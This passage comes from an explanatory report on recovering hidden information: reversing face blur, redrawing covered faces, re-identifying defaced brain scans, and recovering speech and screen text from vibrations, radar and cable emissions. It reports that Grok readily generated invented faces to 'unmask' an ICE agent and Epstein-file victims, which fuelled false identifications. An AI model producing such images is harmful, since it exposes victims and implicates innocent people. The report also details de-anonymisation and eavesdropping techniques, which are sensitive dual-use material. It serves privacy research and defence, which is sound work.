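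They could at least partly reverse 11 of the 15 methods. They counted an attack as successful if recognition software identified more people after it than before, which is a fairly low bar. Across all 15 methods and three recognition systems, the software identified 49.2% of the restored faces on average. The 15 methods included a block shuffle chosen because it is trivial to undo, and the blur was lighter than either strength that Zhai and colleagues later used.

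### The Revelio experiment

Zhai and colleagues call their system Revelio. They assume the attacker has a blurred photograph but not the original, and has collected many clear, labelled photographs of faces from the web or a social network. The attacker wants to restore the face and name the person. In their experiment, the collection was 28,000 portraits of 6,084 people from CelebA-HQ, a public set of celebrity photographs. They blurred other portraits at two strengths, light (σ = 5.9) and heavy (σ = 12.5). Every picture was 256 pixels wide.

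First, a diffusion model turns the blurred face into a sharp one. It trained on blurred and clear versions of the portraits in the collection, so unlike the plug-and-play models described earlier, it learned to reverse one particular blur. Its output varies from run to run, so the system generates many versions, matches each to the closest person in the collection, and chooses the person matched most often. Finally, it trains the model further on that person's other photographs and restores the face again.

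The main test used 97 portraits of 50 people who had other photographs in the collection. For comparison, the researchers ran direct recognition, PULSE, a retrained Fantômas model and two general face restorers, GFP-GAN and DifFace. The table shows how often each method led to the right person.

| Method | Light blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recognition, no restoration | 38.1% | 0% |
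| Direct recognition | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| PULSE | 0% | 0% |
| GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| DifFace | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Fantômas | 35.0% | 8.0% |
| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

When the blur was light, all four older restorers did worse than leaving the face blurred. They made the faces look better, but some of the detail they added evidently matched other people.

The 95.9% figure comes from a closed-world test of 97 portraits, in which the right person was always in the collection. For a sample this small, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 90% to 98%, and the actual range is somewhat wider because some people appeared more than once. Zhai and colleagues attribute most of the errors to people who look alike.

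Direct recognition did much worse, but it still identified 51.5% of the people under heavy blur, while ordinary software identified none. That figure isn't an established upper limit for direct recognition. Zhai and colleagues cite around 65% from earlier work by Hanisch and colleagues, and a better direct recogniser might close the gap with restoration, because restoration can't add information about who is in the photograph beyond what the blurred image and the collection already hold.

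### People outside the collection

The researchers also tested Revelio on 97 portraits of 91 people who had no photographs in the collection. Revelio can't name these people correctly, but it can try to detect that they are missing and restore their faces anyway. It flagged 92% of these portraits as showing someone outside the collection, but it also wrongly flagged 12% of the portraits of people who were in it.

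Such error rates can produce many false names, as in the earlier gallery example. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 heavily blurred faces, and 100 belong to people in the collection. If its accuracy stayed the same, Revelio would accept about 88 of those 100 and name about 84 correctly. It would also accept 72 of the other 900 and give each of them a stranger's name, so almost half of the names would be wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 faces belonged to people in the collection, about nine names in ten would be wrong.

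Restoring the faces worked better than identifying the people. Zhai and colleagues measured the difference between the restored and true faces with a recognition-based score, where zero means identical. The heavily blurred images scored 1.50. After the first restoration, people in the collection scored 0.71 and the outsiders that Revelio flagged scored 0.86. So most of the improvement must have come from the blurred image and what the model had learned about other faces, rather than from having seen the person before. The last stage, which uses the matched person's other photographs, improved the score for people in the collection only slightly, to 0.64. If the match is wrong, that stage presumably makes the picture look more like the wrong person.

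Zhai and colleagues consider their restorations of outsiders' faces successful and argue that friends or colleagues could recognise the people shown. That is plausible, but their evidence is similarity scores and example pictures, not a test with people who knew the subjects.

### Countermeasures and warnings

The researchers tried four simple ways to disrupt the attack, all under light blur. Rotating the blurred image by 180 degrees barely helped, as Revelio still found the right person 87.6% of the time. JPEG compression, the standard way to make photograph files smaller, cut the rate to zero. But when the researchers trained the model further on blurred and compressed images, the rate rose to 88.7%. Most photographs online are JPEG files, so a real attacker would often need the model with this further training.

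Adding random noise or using box blur, which gives all nearby pixels equal weight, also cut the rate to zero. The researchers did not retrain Revelio against either method, so these methods may only stop an attacker who hasn't prepared for them. The failure with box blur shows that Revelio depends heavily on the kind of blur it has learned. Zhai and colleagues recommend covering the whole face with a solid block instead.

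The researchers notified Adobe, Apple, the US Federal Trade Commission, and the developers of OpenCV and PyTorch, two software libraries that include Gaussian blur. Apple, Adobe and PyTorch acknowledged the report. The researchers want photo software to warn users that Gaussian blur does not reliably anonymise a face.

### Real photographs and unknown blur

An attacker who finds a blurred photograph online usually won't know how strongly it was blurred, but this seems to be a minor obstacle for Gaussian blur. Zhai and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the width of the area over which the blur averages. Its estimates were off by less than one pixel on average, and Revelio still worked when the estimate was off by up to six pixels. Revelio also worked on examples with unusual combinations of width and spread, as long as the result looked similar to a blur it had learned.

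The quality of the photographs may matter more. The test portraits were sharp and mostly front-facing, and Zhai and colleagues leave side views and low-resolution faces to future work. A bystander in a news photograph may be small, turned away and badly lit, so the photograph contains less information about the face even before blurring.

The evidence from real photographs is limited and informal. In their June 2026 article, anlen and Ivens, who work on human rights documentation at WITNESS and Human Rights Watch, describe running a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial "refocusing" tools. The tools produced plausible faces, but the test did not establish that these were the children's real faces. anlen and Ivens argue that the results still reduced the children's anonymity by suggesting their age, gender and ethnicity. Some of these details may have come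 from the photograph, since blur preserves skin colour, and others may have been guesses. They also report that people have used open-source tools to identify Tinder users who liked their profiles, but they give no success rate.

They conclude that blurring "as we have known it, is over". Human Rights Watch had already changed its practice in 2024, and now avoids recording identifiable features of people who need anonymity, for example by filming them from behind. However, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) write in *HYDRO* that techniques like pixelation and blurring "typically ensure strong privacy protection". That remark introduces a paper about replacing faces with synthetic ones, and it is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Gaussian blur. It is more defensible for coarse pixelation, at least when an attacker has a single photograph that could show any of many people. But for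 someone whose safety depends on anonymity, the lack of a rigorous test on real photographs is a poor reason to rely on blur, because a published picture remains available to future attackers with better tools.

Consumer software still offered blurring and pixelation in late 2026. In *These Google Photos features are now available to even more users*, Gangwar (2026) reported in September that Google was releasing a Redact pen for Android phones worldwide. The pen hides sensitive information in a Mosaic, Mosaic Light or Blur style. Samsung, OPPO and OnePlus already had similar tools, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos could finally let you hide sensitive details in your pics* (2026). In a hands-on test before the release, Android Authority (2026) described Google's Blur style as "noise-based", so the results for Gaussian blur may not apply to it. A mosaic protects less when more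 blocks cover the hidden face or number, and a user who wants to keep the picture attractive may well choose too many.

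## Can a face be recovered once it has been covered or cut out?

A solid cover hides a face better than blur does, because it removes the pixels underneath. A generative model can still draw a convincing face in the gap, but it has to guess the hidden part from the visible one. The person may still be recognisable if the cover was too small or the model had seen other photographs of them. When the guess is wrong, people can blame a stranger, as happened to two men in January 2026. Medical researchers have a similar problem in three dimensions, since they often cut the face out of a head scan before sharing it.

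### What a cover leaves

Split a photograph into a visible part v and a hidden part h. If someone paints h black, the measurement y consists of v alone, so

p(h | y) = p(h | v)

The right side measures how common each kind of mouth or chin is among people whose visible parts look like this. A blurred picture also contains a weakened copy of h, so an attacker can test each guess by blurring it and comparing the result with the picture. A black box leaves no such copy, so the attacker can't rule out any mouth that joins up with the cheeks.

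Age, sex and ancestry affect the whole face, so visible eyes and a forehead give some clues about a hidden jaw. They give almost none about a scar or a crooked tooth. Even a perfect model would do no better, because recovery is limited by how strongly the visible and hidden parts of a face are correlated.

The cover also has to be large enough. Since the mid-20th century, doctors have published patients' photographs with a black bar over the eyes. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this bar and 13 other ways of covering parts of a face in *How much of a face is a face*. They started with 10,000 computer-generated portraits, filled in each covered area with a diffusion model, and used an open-source recognition program to compare the result with the original. They dropped every portrait for which any filling failed, which left 8,702.

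With only the eyes covered, the program matched 98.9% of the completed faces to their originals, and the rate was about the same when any other single feature was covered. With three features covered, the rate fell to between 47% and 71%, depending on which three. With the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth all covered, it was 33.9%, and nearly doubling the covered area beyond that made little difference.

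These figures overstate how well an attacker would do. The program compared each completed face with the same photograph that Cho and colleagues had masked, so the pose, lighting and every uncovered feature were identical. The match rates also leave out how many strangers would have matched. Stable Diffusion helped to create the test portraits, which may have made them easier for a related model to complete. The result for the black bar is still convincing, but the model's skill at drawing eyes probably contributed little to it, because the bar left most of the face visible.

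### Unmasking with commercial chatbots

Cooper and Farid (2026) ran a test closer to what people do online. They removed everything below the bridge of the nose from photographs of 400 people, half of them women, with 100 from each of four racial groups. They then used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to draw the missing half. They used Grok, the chatbot on X, for only 80 of the faces because it offered no automated access for image editing.

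The recognition system ArcFace scored how closely each result resembled the original, on a scale from −1 to 1. For comparison, the researchers also scored 100 pairs of photographs of the same person in different settings, and pairs of photographs of different people of the same sex and race. They also collected photographs of 91 US senators wearing real masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits.

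| What ArcFace compared | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Photographs of two different people | 0.04 |
| Original and lower half redrawn by Gemini | 0.52 |
| Original and lower half redrawn by Grok | 0.51 |
| Original and lower half redrawn by ChatGPT | 0.34 |
| Senator's portrait and face unmasked by ChatGPT | 0.41 |
| Senator's portrait and face unmasked by Gemini | 0.37 |

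The redrawn faces look more like the right person than a stranger does, but much less than another real photograph of that person does. The scores for the 400 faces may be higher than they would be in real use, because the original and redrawn pictures share the same pose and lighting. They may also be lower, because the test removes the whole lower half of the face, while a real mask shows some of the shape of the nose and jaw.

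A recognition system uses a threshold to turn such a score into a yes or no. Cooper and Farid set five thresholds, with expected false-match rates ranging from one in 100 pairs of strangers to one in a million. They counted how many of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits and repeated the count with a newer system, AdaFace.

| False match rate | Senators missed by ArcFace | Senators missed by AdaFace |
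|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 44.5% |

With two real photographs of the same person, the miss rate was below 0.01% at every threshold.

### Are these results reassuring?

Cooper and Farid conclude that AI unmasking is unsuitable for identifying people. Searching a large collection of faces requires a strict threshold to avoid matching strangers, and at the strictest one, ArcFace failed to recognise more than half of the senators. Results also vary between runs. When ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The strictest threshold is about 0.4, so the same photograph would have matched in some runs and not in others. Gemini's 100 attempts at one senator scored between 0.21 and 0.36, so none would have matched.

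The same table is less reassuring for people who wear masks to stay anonymous. About 92% of the unmasked senators matched at the loosest threshold, and 48% matched at the strictest. A match at the loosest threshold means little in a gallery of 10,000 people, because about 100 strangers would match too. But the strictest threshold should match almost no strangers, so an attacker who can tolerate many failed searches might trust the ones that succeed.

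That reading relies on false match rates that Cooper and Farid measured on ordinary photographs. They did not report how often an unmasked face matches a stranger, and a model that fills gaps with typical features could well produce more such matches. The strictest rates are also extrapolated. The 400 faces make fewer than 80,000 pairs, too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly, so that threshold comes from a bell curve fitted to the scores.

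The study doesn't separate the possible reasons for a match, which is a bigger problem for both readings. The upper half of the face is real and may be enough for the software to find a match. The model may also have inferred the lower half accurately, or reproduced a famous politician's face from its training data. Cooper and Farid mention that a public figure's frequent appearance in training data may affect the result, but they did not test this. Fame is a less likely explanation for the scores of the 400 faces, but there the visible half came from the same photograph as the original.

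It is unclear whether the redrawn half made the senators easier or harder to recognise. Simple controls would help, such as scoring the masked photograph by itself, giving every senator the same average lower face, and repeating the test with people who have no photographs online. Cooper and Farid mention recognition systems that compare masked faces directly with known ones, but set them aside because their study concerns people whose identity is entirely unknown. That distinction makes sense if someone posts a reconstructed picture in the hope that a viewer knows the person. It makes less sense for a computer search, because a reconstructed face also has to be matched against a collection of known faces.

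The senators' match rates are probably higher than a private person's would be, because the model has not memorized the private person's face. The only personal information in that person's finished picture is what the mask left uncovered.

### Invented faces in real investigations

In September 2025, someone shot and killed the activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The FBI published grainy pictures of a person in a cap and sunglasses, and people tried to sharpen them with AI. A Utah sheriff's office shared one result on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared it with the FBI's picture and found a watch that the original did not show, a meaningless symbol on the cap and an extra person in the background. The editing also changed the shape of the nose and lips, according to AAP's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods*.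 FOX 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reported that such pictures had fooled some local law enforcement.

The invented details did the most harm after the arrest. People compared the suspect's police photograph with the AI version, saw that the ears, mouth and facial structure differed, and claimed that the FBI had caught the wrong person. A false reconstruction can therefore lead people to doubt an identification as well as to make one.

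In January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok to remove the mask in stills from a bystander's video, and Grok created a face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions that circulated, including one in which the man was smiling. People soon began sharing the pictures with the name Steve Grove.

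Two men with that name became targets, though neither had anything to do with the shooting. One owns a gun shop in Missouri and told Tuquero he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it was monitoring what it believed was a coordinated disinformation campaign.

The name may not have come from the picture. Cooper and Farid write that the unmasked image led to the misidentification, but NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) found the origin of the name unclear. Tuquero notes that the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the pictures. In a country of more than 300 million people, an invented face will resemble many real ones, so a resemblance can make a rumour look confirmed even if the name came from elsewhere. News organisations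 identified the agent without the AI pictures. Officials said that a car had dragged him the previous June, and the details matched a court filing that named him.

A few weeks later, the US Department of Justice released more than three million pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The law required it to hide information that could identify victims, but X users asked Grok to uncover the hidden faces. The investigative group Bellingcat reviewed 31 such requests from 30 January to 5 February, and Grok generated images for 27 of them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026), which summarises Bellingcat's report of 10 February, adds that later requests appeared to be blocked after the group contacted X. One post asking Grok to reveal a face had more than 17.6 million views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

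The 27 images show how readily Grok complied, but they give no reason to think that any of the faces was right. Giancarlo Fiorella, Bellingcat's research director, explained in CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026) that Grok can't determine what a black box hides, so its output is a guess based on other clues in the picture. DW warns that these invented faces create false leads and may hurt the victims further, and a woman who resembles one could be wrongly linked to the case.

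Investigators with proper recognition software can make the same mistake. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, guidance hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a search with a surveillance picture that returned the right person's police photograph, but with a low score. After a generative tool sharpened the picture, the right person was no longer among the candidates. The guidance warns that such tools can also give strangers high scores. Its main rule is that anyone who searches with an AI-enhanced face must judge the candidates against the original image. This seems right, because the enhanced face is then used only to find candidates and never to confirm a match. When the face is masked, the rule also makes the examiner acknowledge how little of it there is to compare.

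### Cutting the face out of a head scan

Three-dimensional MRI and CT scans of the head are usually meant to show the brain or a tumour, but many also capture the skin, and software can turn its surface into a recognisable face. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) describes two tests of this risk by Schwarz and colleagues. In 2019, commercial face recognition software matched photographs of 83% of participants to the correct scan out of 84. Two years later, an updated version did so for 97% of 157 people. Both tests were closed-world, meaning that every photograph had a matching scan.

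To prevent such matches, researchers "deface" scans before sharing them. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four defacing tools on scans from 88 brain patients and 97 patients with head and neck cancer. It measured protection with the AUC, which here is the chance that ArcFace gives a higher score to an original and a defaced scan of the same patient than to a pair from two different patients. At 0.5 the software does no better than chance, and at 1 it always scores the same-patient pair higher.

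| Tool | How it hides the face | AUC across types of scan |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshear | Cuts away everything in front of one slanting plane | 0.61–0.74 |
| Carina's deidentifier | Fills in and blurs the surface | 0.59–0.80 |
| mri_reface | Replaces the face with an average one | 0.70–0.91 |
| biometric_mask | Removes part of the face along two planes | 0.76–0.94 |

Cutting away more of the head protects the patient better but damages more of the scan. In the brain patients, Quickshear changed the measured volume of the mouth cavity by 87% on average and that of the lower jaw by 62%, which could make the scans useless for planning radiation near the mouth. Wang and colleagues prefer Carina's tool and mri_reface as compromises. They had no photographs of the patients, so they compared defaced scans with the originals. An attacker with only an ordinary photograph would presumably do worse.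 Wang and colleagues also excluded scans on which a tool had failed, but a careless release might include such scans.

Schwarz and colleagues tested three tools that remove the face from scans. Face-recognition software still matched 10% of the scans for two of the tools and 3% for the third. These figures are close to the share of scans in which part of the face had survived, and the software was highly accurate on those scans, so most of the matches came from incomplete removal.

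### Putting a face back

*Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts* states that removing the facial voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, cannot be reversed, whereas blurring them might be. The removed voxels are indeed lost, but when Schwarz and colleagues filled the gap with an average face, the match rates rose from 10% to 33% and 38% for two tools, and from 3% to 28% for the third.

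The average face was a template made from a whole population, so it contained no information about the patient. The extra matches must have come from what was left of the scan, such as the shape of the head or the edge of the cut. Presumably the recognition software could use these clues only once it had a complete face, which the prior supplied without guessing anything about the patient.

We can infer little about a search through a city from a match rate of 38% among 157 people. No collection of paired scans and photographs is big enough to test a search of that size, so Jwa and colleagues simulated it. They represented each person as a list of 1,000 random numbers and made a noisy copy of each list to stand for the second record. They adjusted the noise until a program found the right person among 157 about as often as Schwarz and colleagues had, then added more people. They based the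 larger groups on the population of the Pittsburgh area.

| Possible participants | Number | Face removed | Average face filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the original test | 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| Black women aged 25–29 | 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Women aged 25–29 | 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Women aged 20–49 | 423,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| All adults aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

For realistic groups, the estimated chance of picking the right person is 0.03% to 0.8% after the face is removed, and 0.6% to 8.6% if the attacker also fills in a face. Jwa and colleagues consider the removal figures low but call the highest figure for filled-in faces concerning. Researchers commonly share a person's age, sex and race along with the scan, and each one shortens the list of candidates.

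Even the smallest figure, 0.03%, is about 260 times the success rate of a random guess among 865,000 people. Still, an attacker who named the top candidate would be wrong 9,997 times in 10,000. In the simulation, the attacker also has photographs of everyone in the area, which few real attackers have.

The estimate may be too low for other reasons. Someone who already suspects that one of 20 colleagues took part in a study has a much easier task than someone searching a city. The simulated features are independent random numbers, so the difficulty of telling real heads apart may change differently as a crowd grows. The match rates for filled-in faces come from an average template, not a generative model that adapts the face to the skull around it. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2019 and 2020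 in which deep learning produced plausible faces from defaced scans. Whether such a model would do better than the template depends on how closely the skull and remaining skin determine the missing nose and mouth, since a plausible but wrong nose could lower the match rate.

### Recognising the brain

Removing the face leaves the brain, which most researchers want to study. The brain's shape differs from person to person and stays fairly stable for years, so an attacker can match two scans of the same person without restoring a face. In Bajar's earlier test of four defacing methods, comparing brain features still identified the right person 66% to 73% of the time.

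The newer study by Bajar and colleagues shows that sharing a scan's embedding, a numerical summary computed by a model, instead of the scan itself may not prevent identification. They computed embeddings with five existing models, none trained to identify people. In a dataset of 69 people, the closest match to a scan's embedding came from the same person up to 99% of the time. In another dataset of 150 people, the match rate exceeded 90% with the most revealing model. Both were closed-world tests on small groups, and some people had as many as 12 scans, which gave the attack several chances to find the right person.

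These attacks link one scan to another, so to identify someone, the attacker needs a second scan that already has a name attached, for example from a hospital's records. A brain may be just as distinctive as a face, but a face is far more useful to most attackers because almost everyone has a photograph on social media and few people have a brain scan there.

That difference is central to the ratings in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 specialists rated 34 kinds of brain data from 1 to 5, both on how likely the data are to reveal who someone is and on how likely they are to single someone out. Singling someone out means distinguishing them from others, or linking two of their records, without naming them.

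| Kind of scan | Revealing who someone is | Singling someone out |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MRI or CT | 4 | 5 |
| Face removed | 2 | 4 |
| Everything but the brain removed | 2 | 4 |

The experts classed only unaltered MRI and CT scans as "identifiable". They classed scans without a face as "distinctive", along with 19 other kinds of data. They first rated these scans 3 for revealing identity, then lowered the rating to 2 after discussion. The lower rating applies only if the patient has no visible abnormality of the skull or brain and the tool removes the face instead of blurring it, since an attacker might reverse the blur. The experts also accept that a model can draw a new face on a defaced scan, and advise checking whether ears and teeth remain.

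The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates. They aren't independent of the earlier estimate, because Jwa took part and the paper relies on the Pittsburgh simulation. Most of the participants are brain-imaging researchers, who have a professional interest in sharing scans, and they complain that papers that call mere uniqueness "identification" harm data sharing. But the evidence so far supports their distinction between the two. Their low rating for defaced scans depends on there being few public collections of named brain scans, and they say the ratings may need revision as such collections grow. If a hospital's named scans leaked, an attacker could use them to find the same patients in research data, even if every face had been cut out perfectly.

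## Can speech and screens be recovered from poor recordings and stray signals?

Researchers have recovered speech from recordings that people can't understand, from phone vibrations and from radar reflections. They have also read text from the radio waves that leak from a monitor cable. The recovery is usually partial. The best recent systems for unrestricted speech get between half and two-thirds of the words right in a laboratory, and the wrong words often form sensible sentences. A recording can still reveal who was speaking even after every word is lost.

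### Why speech survives damage

The vocal cords vibrate at a basic pitch and also produce harmonics at whole-number multiples of that pitch. The mouth and tongue strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, which lets listeners tell vowels apart. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar! An End-to-End Eavesdropping System* that the most important frequencies for understanding speech lie between 500 and 4,000 hertz (cycles per second). Removing everything above 4,000 hertz reduces intelligibility by only about 10%.

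A slow sensor loses more of the sound because a sensor that takes f readings a second can represent frequencies only up to f/2. Higher frequencies fold down into that range, so a tone at frequency h, between f/2 and f, shows up at f − h. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a voice with a pitch of about 191 hertz. At 998 readings a second, the pitch and the second harmonic stay in place, and the third harmonic moves from about 573 hertz to about 425, where nothing else covers it. At 200 readings a second, everything up to 1,000 hertz folds into a band 100 hertz wide, so many different sounds leave the same trace. *From Profiling to Parameterization* (2026), a study of phone motion sensors, adds that the trace also depends on the phone.

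A language model can serve as the prior for choosing between the possible sentences behind a poor recording, because it estimates how likely each sentence is. It can do the same for text inferred from encrypted traffic or speech decoded from the brain. It helps most with ordinary phrases and least with unusual names and random numbers, which are often what a speaker most wants to hide.

Most studies report the word error rate:

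WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add any number of words.

### Words, voice and identity

An attacker may want a transcript, a recording that sounds like the speaker, or only the speaker's name. A defence against one of these may do little against the others.

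Chae and Son (2026), in *From Sound to Occupancy*, studied a sensor that uses sound to detect people in an office but sends out only a short list of numbers for each second of sound. They trained a model to rebuild speech from those numbers, and a speech recogniser run on the result recovered at most 1.0% of the words, compared with 94.3% from 100 lists a second. But when the numbers were simple statistics of the sound in each second, another model identified the correct speaker from among 40 people for 97.8% of the utterances. Chae and Son think this is probably because a speaker's pitch range and tone stay fairly stable over an utterance, so averaging preserves them but loses the quick changes that distinguish words.

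They reduced this figure to 37.5% without making the sensor worse at detecting people, but that is still well above the 2.5% expected from guessing. This was a closed-world test with clean, close-up speech, and an attacker using a microphone across a noisy room would learn less. In one version, extra training to hide the speaker's identity also made it easier to tell their sex, raising the accuracy from 66.7% to 85.5%.

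### Speech degraded for privacy

Some devices blur or scramble speech on purpose but keep enough sound to detect a cough or a running tap. As with blurred faces, how well an attacker can recover the original depends heavily on whether they trained their model on data altered in the same way.

In *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*, Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026) smoothed European Parliament recordings along the time axis, so that neighbouring moments blend. They compared a standard speech recogniser with one trained on smoothed audiobooks and one trained further on smoothed parliamentary speech. The table shows word error rates in per cent. The standard recogniser's rate on the original recordings was 24.5%.

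| Recogniser | Lightest smoothing | Second | Third | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.8 | 104.3 | 101.7 | 104.8 |
| Trained on smoothed audiobooks | 60.4 | 106.9 | 123.4 | 126.4 |
| Also trained on smoothed parliamentary speech | 41.3 | 78.7 | 97.4 | 112.5 |

A prepared attacker could still recover more than half the words from a recording with the lightest smoothing, but a developer who tested it only with the standard recogniser would conclude that it hides practically everything. The heaviest smoothing held up against all three.

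Much of the last improvement came from training on terms that people were likely to mention. Rajasekhar and colleagues counted how many of the names, dates, laws and organisations in the test each recogniser got right at least once. The extra training raised this share from 13% to 46% for terms that appeared only in the parliamentary training data, but only from 60% to 62% for terms that were also in the audiobooks. People's names remained hard, and the best recogniser found only about 5% even of those in its training data. The protection therefore depends partly on what the attacker already knows about the speaker's affairs.

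Other methods have had less demanding tests. *Enforcing Speech Content Privacy in Environmental Sound Recordings using Segment-wise Waveform Reversal* (2025) plays short stretches of speech backwards, which raised the error rate of standard recognisers from 9.4% to 97.9%. This result may not hold for a recogniser trained on reversed speech. Rajasekhar and colleagues also shuffled half-second blocks of sound and got error rates above 100%, but they did not test an attacker who tries to put the blocks back in order. Many audio systems keep common sound features instead of the recording, but these don't reliably hide words either. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) cites an earlier result in which recognisers trained on such features had an average error rate of 44.43%.

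An average can also hide large differences between speakers. In *CLEAR*, Chhaglani, Kandepuneni and colleagues (2026) applied a speech-removing filter at one fixed setting to 100 short clips. A strong recogniser's error rate on speech sounds ranged from 45% to 100%. It averaged 61% for one speaker, a man with Canadian English, and 94% for another, who had a German accent. So the same setting may protect some members of a household much better than others.

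### Speech from a phone's vibrations

When a phone plays speech through its loudspeaker, its body shakes slightly, and its gyroscope, which measures rotation, picks up the movement. Ji and colleagues played audiobook sentences on six recent phones and tried to transcribe them from the gyroscope readings alone. They had trained their recogniser entirely on simulated vibrations, so an attacker would not need to collect recordings from the victim's model of phone. The recogniser got 52.1% of the words right, compared with 25.9% for an earlier method trained on real readings from one phone and tested on others.

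Conditions mattered a great deal. Each row below changes one thing about the basic test.

| Condition | Words right |
|---|---|
| Full volume, phone on a hard table | 52.1% |
| The same, after a language model corrected the text | 60.1% |
| Held in the hand | 45.7% |
| 80% volume | 34.7% |
| 60% volume | 19.2% |
| About half as many readings a second | 32.4% |
| No more than 200 readings a second | 2.3% |

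The last figure is the most useful for defence. Android normally limits apps to 200 sensor readings a second, and at that rate the recogniser failed almost completely, even after Ji and colleagues had retrained it for the lower rate. The readings contained too little speech for the recogniser to fill the gaps using what it had learned about English. However, 26 of the 50 phones they surveyed let apps take readings faster than the normal limit.

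Correcting the text with a language model raised accuracy by eight percentage points. Of every 100 nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the meaning, the recogniser got about 40 right. The language model corrected about 16 of the other 60 and made about three of the 40 wrong. Prior knowledge contributed more than those eight points, because the recogniser had itself learned from 960 hours of read English. With a fifth of that speech and the same gyroscope readings, it got 29.6% of the words right.

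The language model may do less well on a private conversation than in this test, because the test sentences come from public-domain books that may have been in its training data. The method picks up only what the phone's own loudspeaker plays, not sound from earphones or people talking in the room, so during a call it exposes what the person at the other end says.

A computer mouse can also act as a crude microphone. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (2025) used the optical sensor of a high-performance mouse to pick up desk vibrations, and reported recognition accuracy of roughly 42% to 61% in controlled conditions.

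### Speech from radar

Radar can measure vibrations from a distance. Han and colleagues pointed a commercial radar at a thin film near a loudspeaker. The film hung half a metre from the loudspeaker, and the radar was another metre and a half away. They used a GAN to clean the signal and fill in missing frequencies. A standard speech recogniser had a word error rate of 86.8% on the raw signal and 69.9% on the GAN's output. When they retrained the recogniser on GAN output, the rate fell to 34.2%. The rate on the original speech was 7.2%.

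The GAN removed 17 percentage points of error, and retraining the recogniser removed another 36. It is unclear whether an attacker needs the GAN, because Han and colleagues did not report results for a recogniser retrained on the raw signal. The GAN can't add information about which words the loudspeaker played. It mainly makes the signal sound like speech, and 20 listeners rated the quality of its output 4.14 out of 5 on average, but a standard recogniser still got most of the words wrong.

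The error rates were measured on new sentences in voices the system had trained on. Sound quality was somewhat lower for new voices. It also fell when the radar was 4.5 metres away or when glass stood in between, and it fell most at an angle of 45 degrees or with quiet speech. The method also requires someone to get a suitable film into the room beforehand.

Radar can also pick up speech from a phone's earpiece, which vibrates far less than a loudspeaker. In *Wireless-Tap*, Basak and Gowda (2025) got up to 59.25% of the words right at 50 centimetres but only 2% at three metres. Using radar to pick up speech directly from a person is harder still. *RadarVox* (2026) explains that a radar aimed at the throat measures the vibration before the mouth and tongue shape it into words, so part of the speech is missing. *RadEar* (2026) adds that walls heavily weaken the usual radar signals and that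 many systems need precise alignment.

### Text from a monitor cable

Electrical equipment gives off weak radio waves that depend on what it is doing. In the 1980s Wim van Eck publicly demonstrated that an eavesdropper could use these waves to see what was on a screen. Modern HDMI cables are harder to read than older analogue ones because they send each colour value as a ten-bit code. *Deep-TEMPEST* (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) used a receiver that takes at most 50 million samples a second. An ordinary high-definition monitor receives 148.5 million pixels a second, so each sample mixes about three pixels.

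Researchers trained a neural network to turn a screen's stray radio signal back into the picture. About 1,300 of their roughly 3,500 examples were real captures, and the rest were simulated. The network lowered the share of wrong characters in the recovered text by more than 60 percentage points compared with earlier software.

Part of that gain came from using more of the signal, rather than from what the network had learned about how text looks. Earlier programs first reduced the signal to a grey picture, which discarded part of it. Fernández and colleagues gave the network the full signal and report that this alone improved the results significantly. The attacker must be close by, for example behind the wall next to the monitor, or leave an antenna near the cable. The study does not cover the newest version of HDMI.

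How much errors in recovered text matter depends on what was on the screen. A reader can understand a message with one wrong character in ten, but a password with even one wrong character is useless, and no language model can repair it if it is random.

### How a fluent transcript can be wrong

When a recording is poor, the recogniser falls back on whichever sentence is most likely in general, so a transcript can read well and still be wrong.

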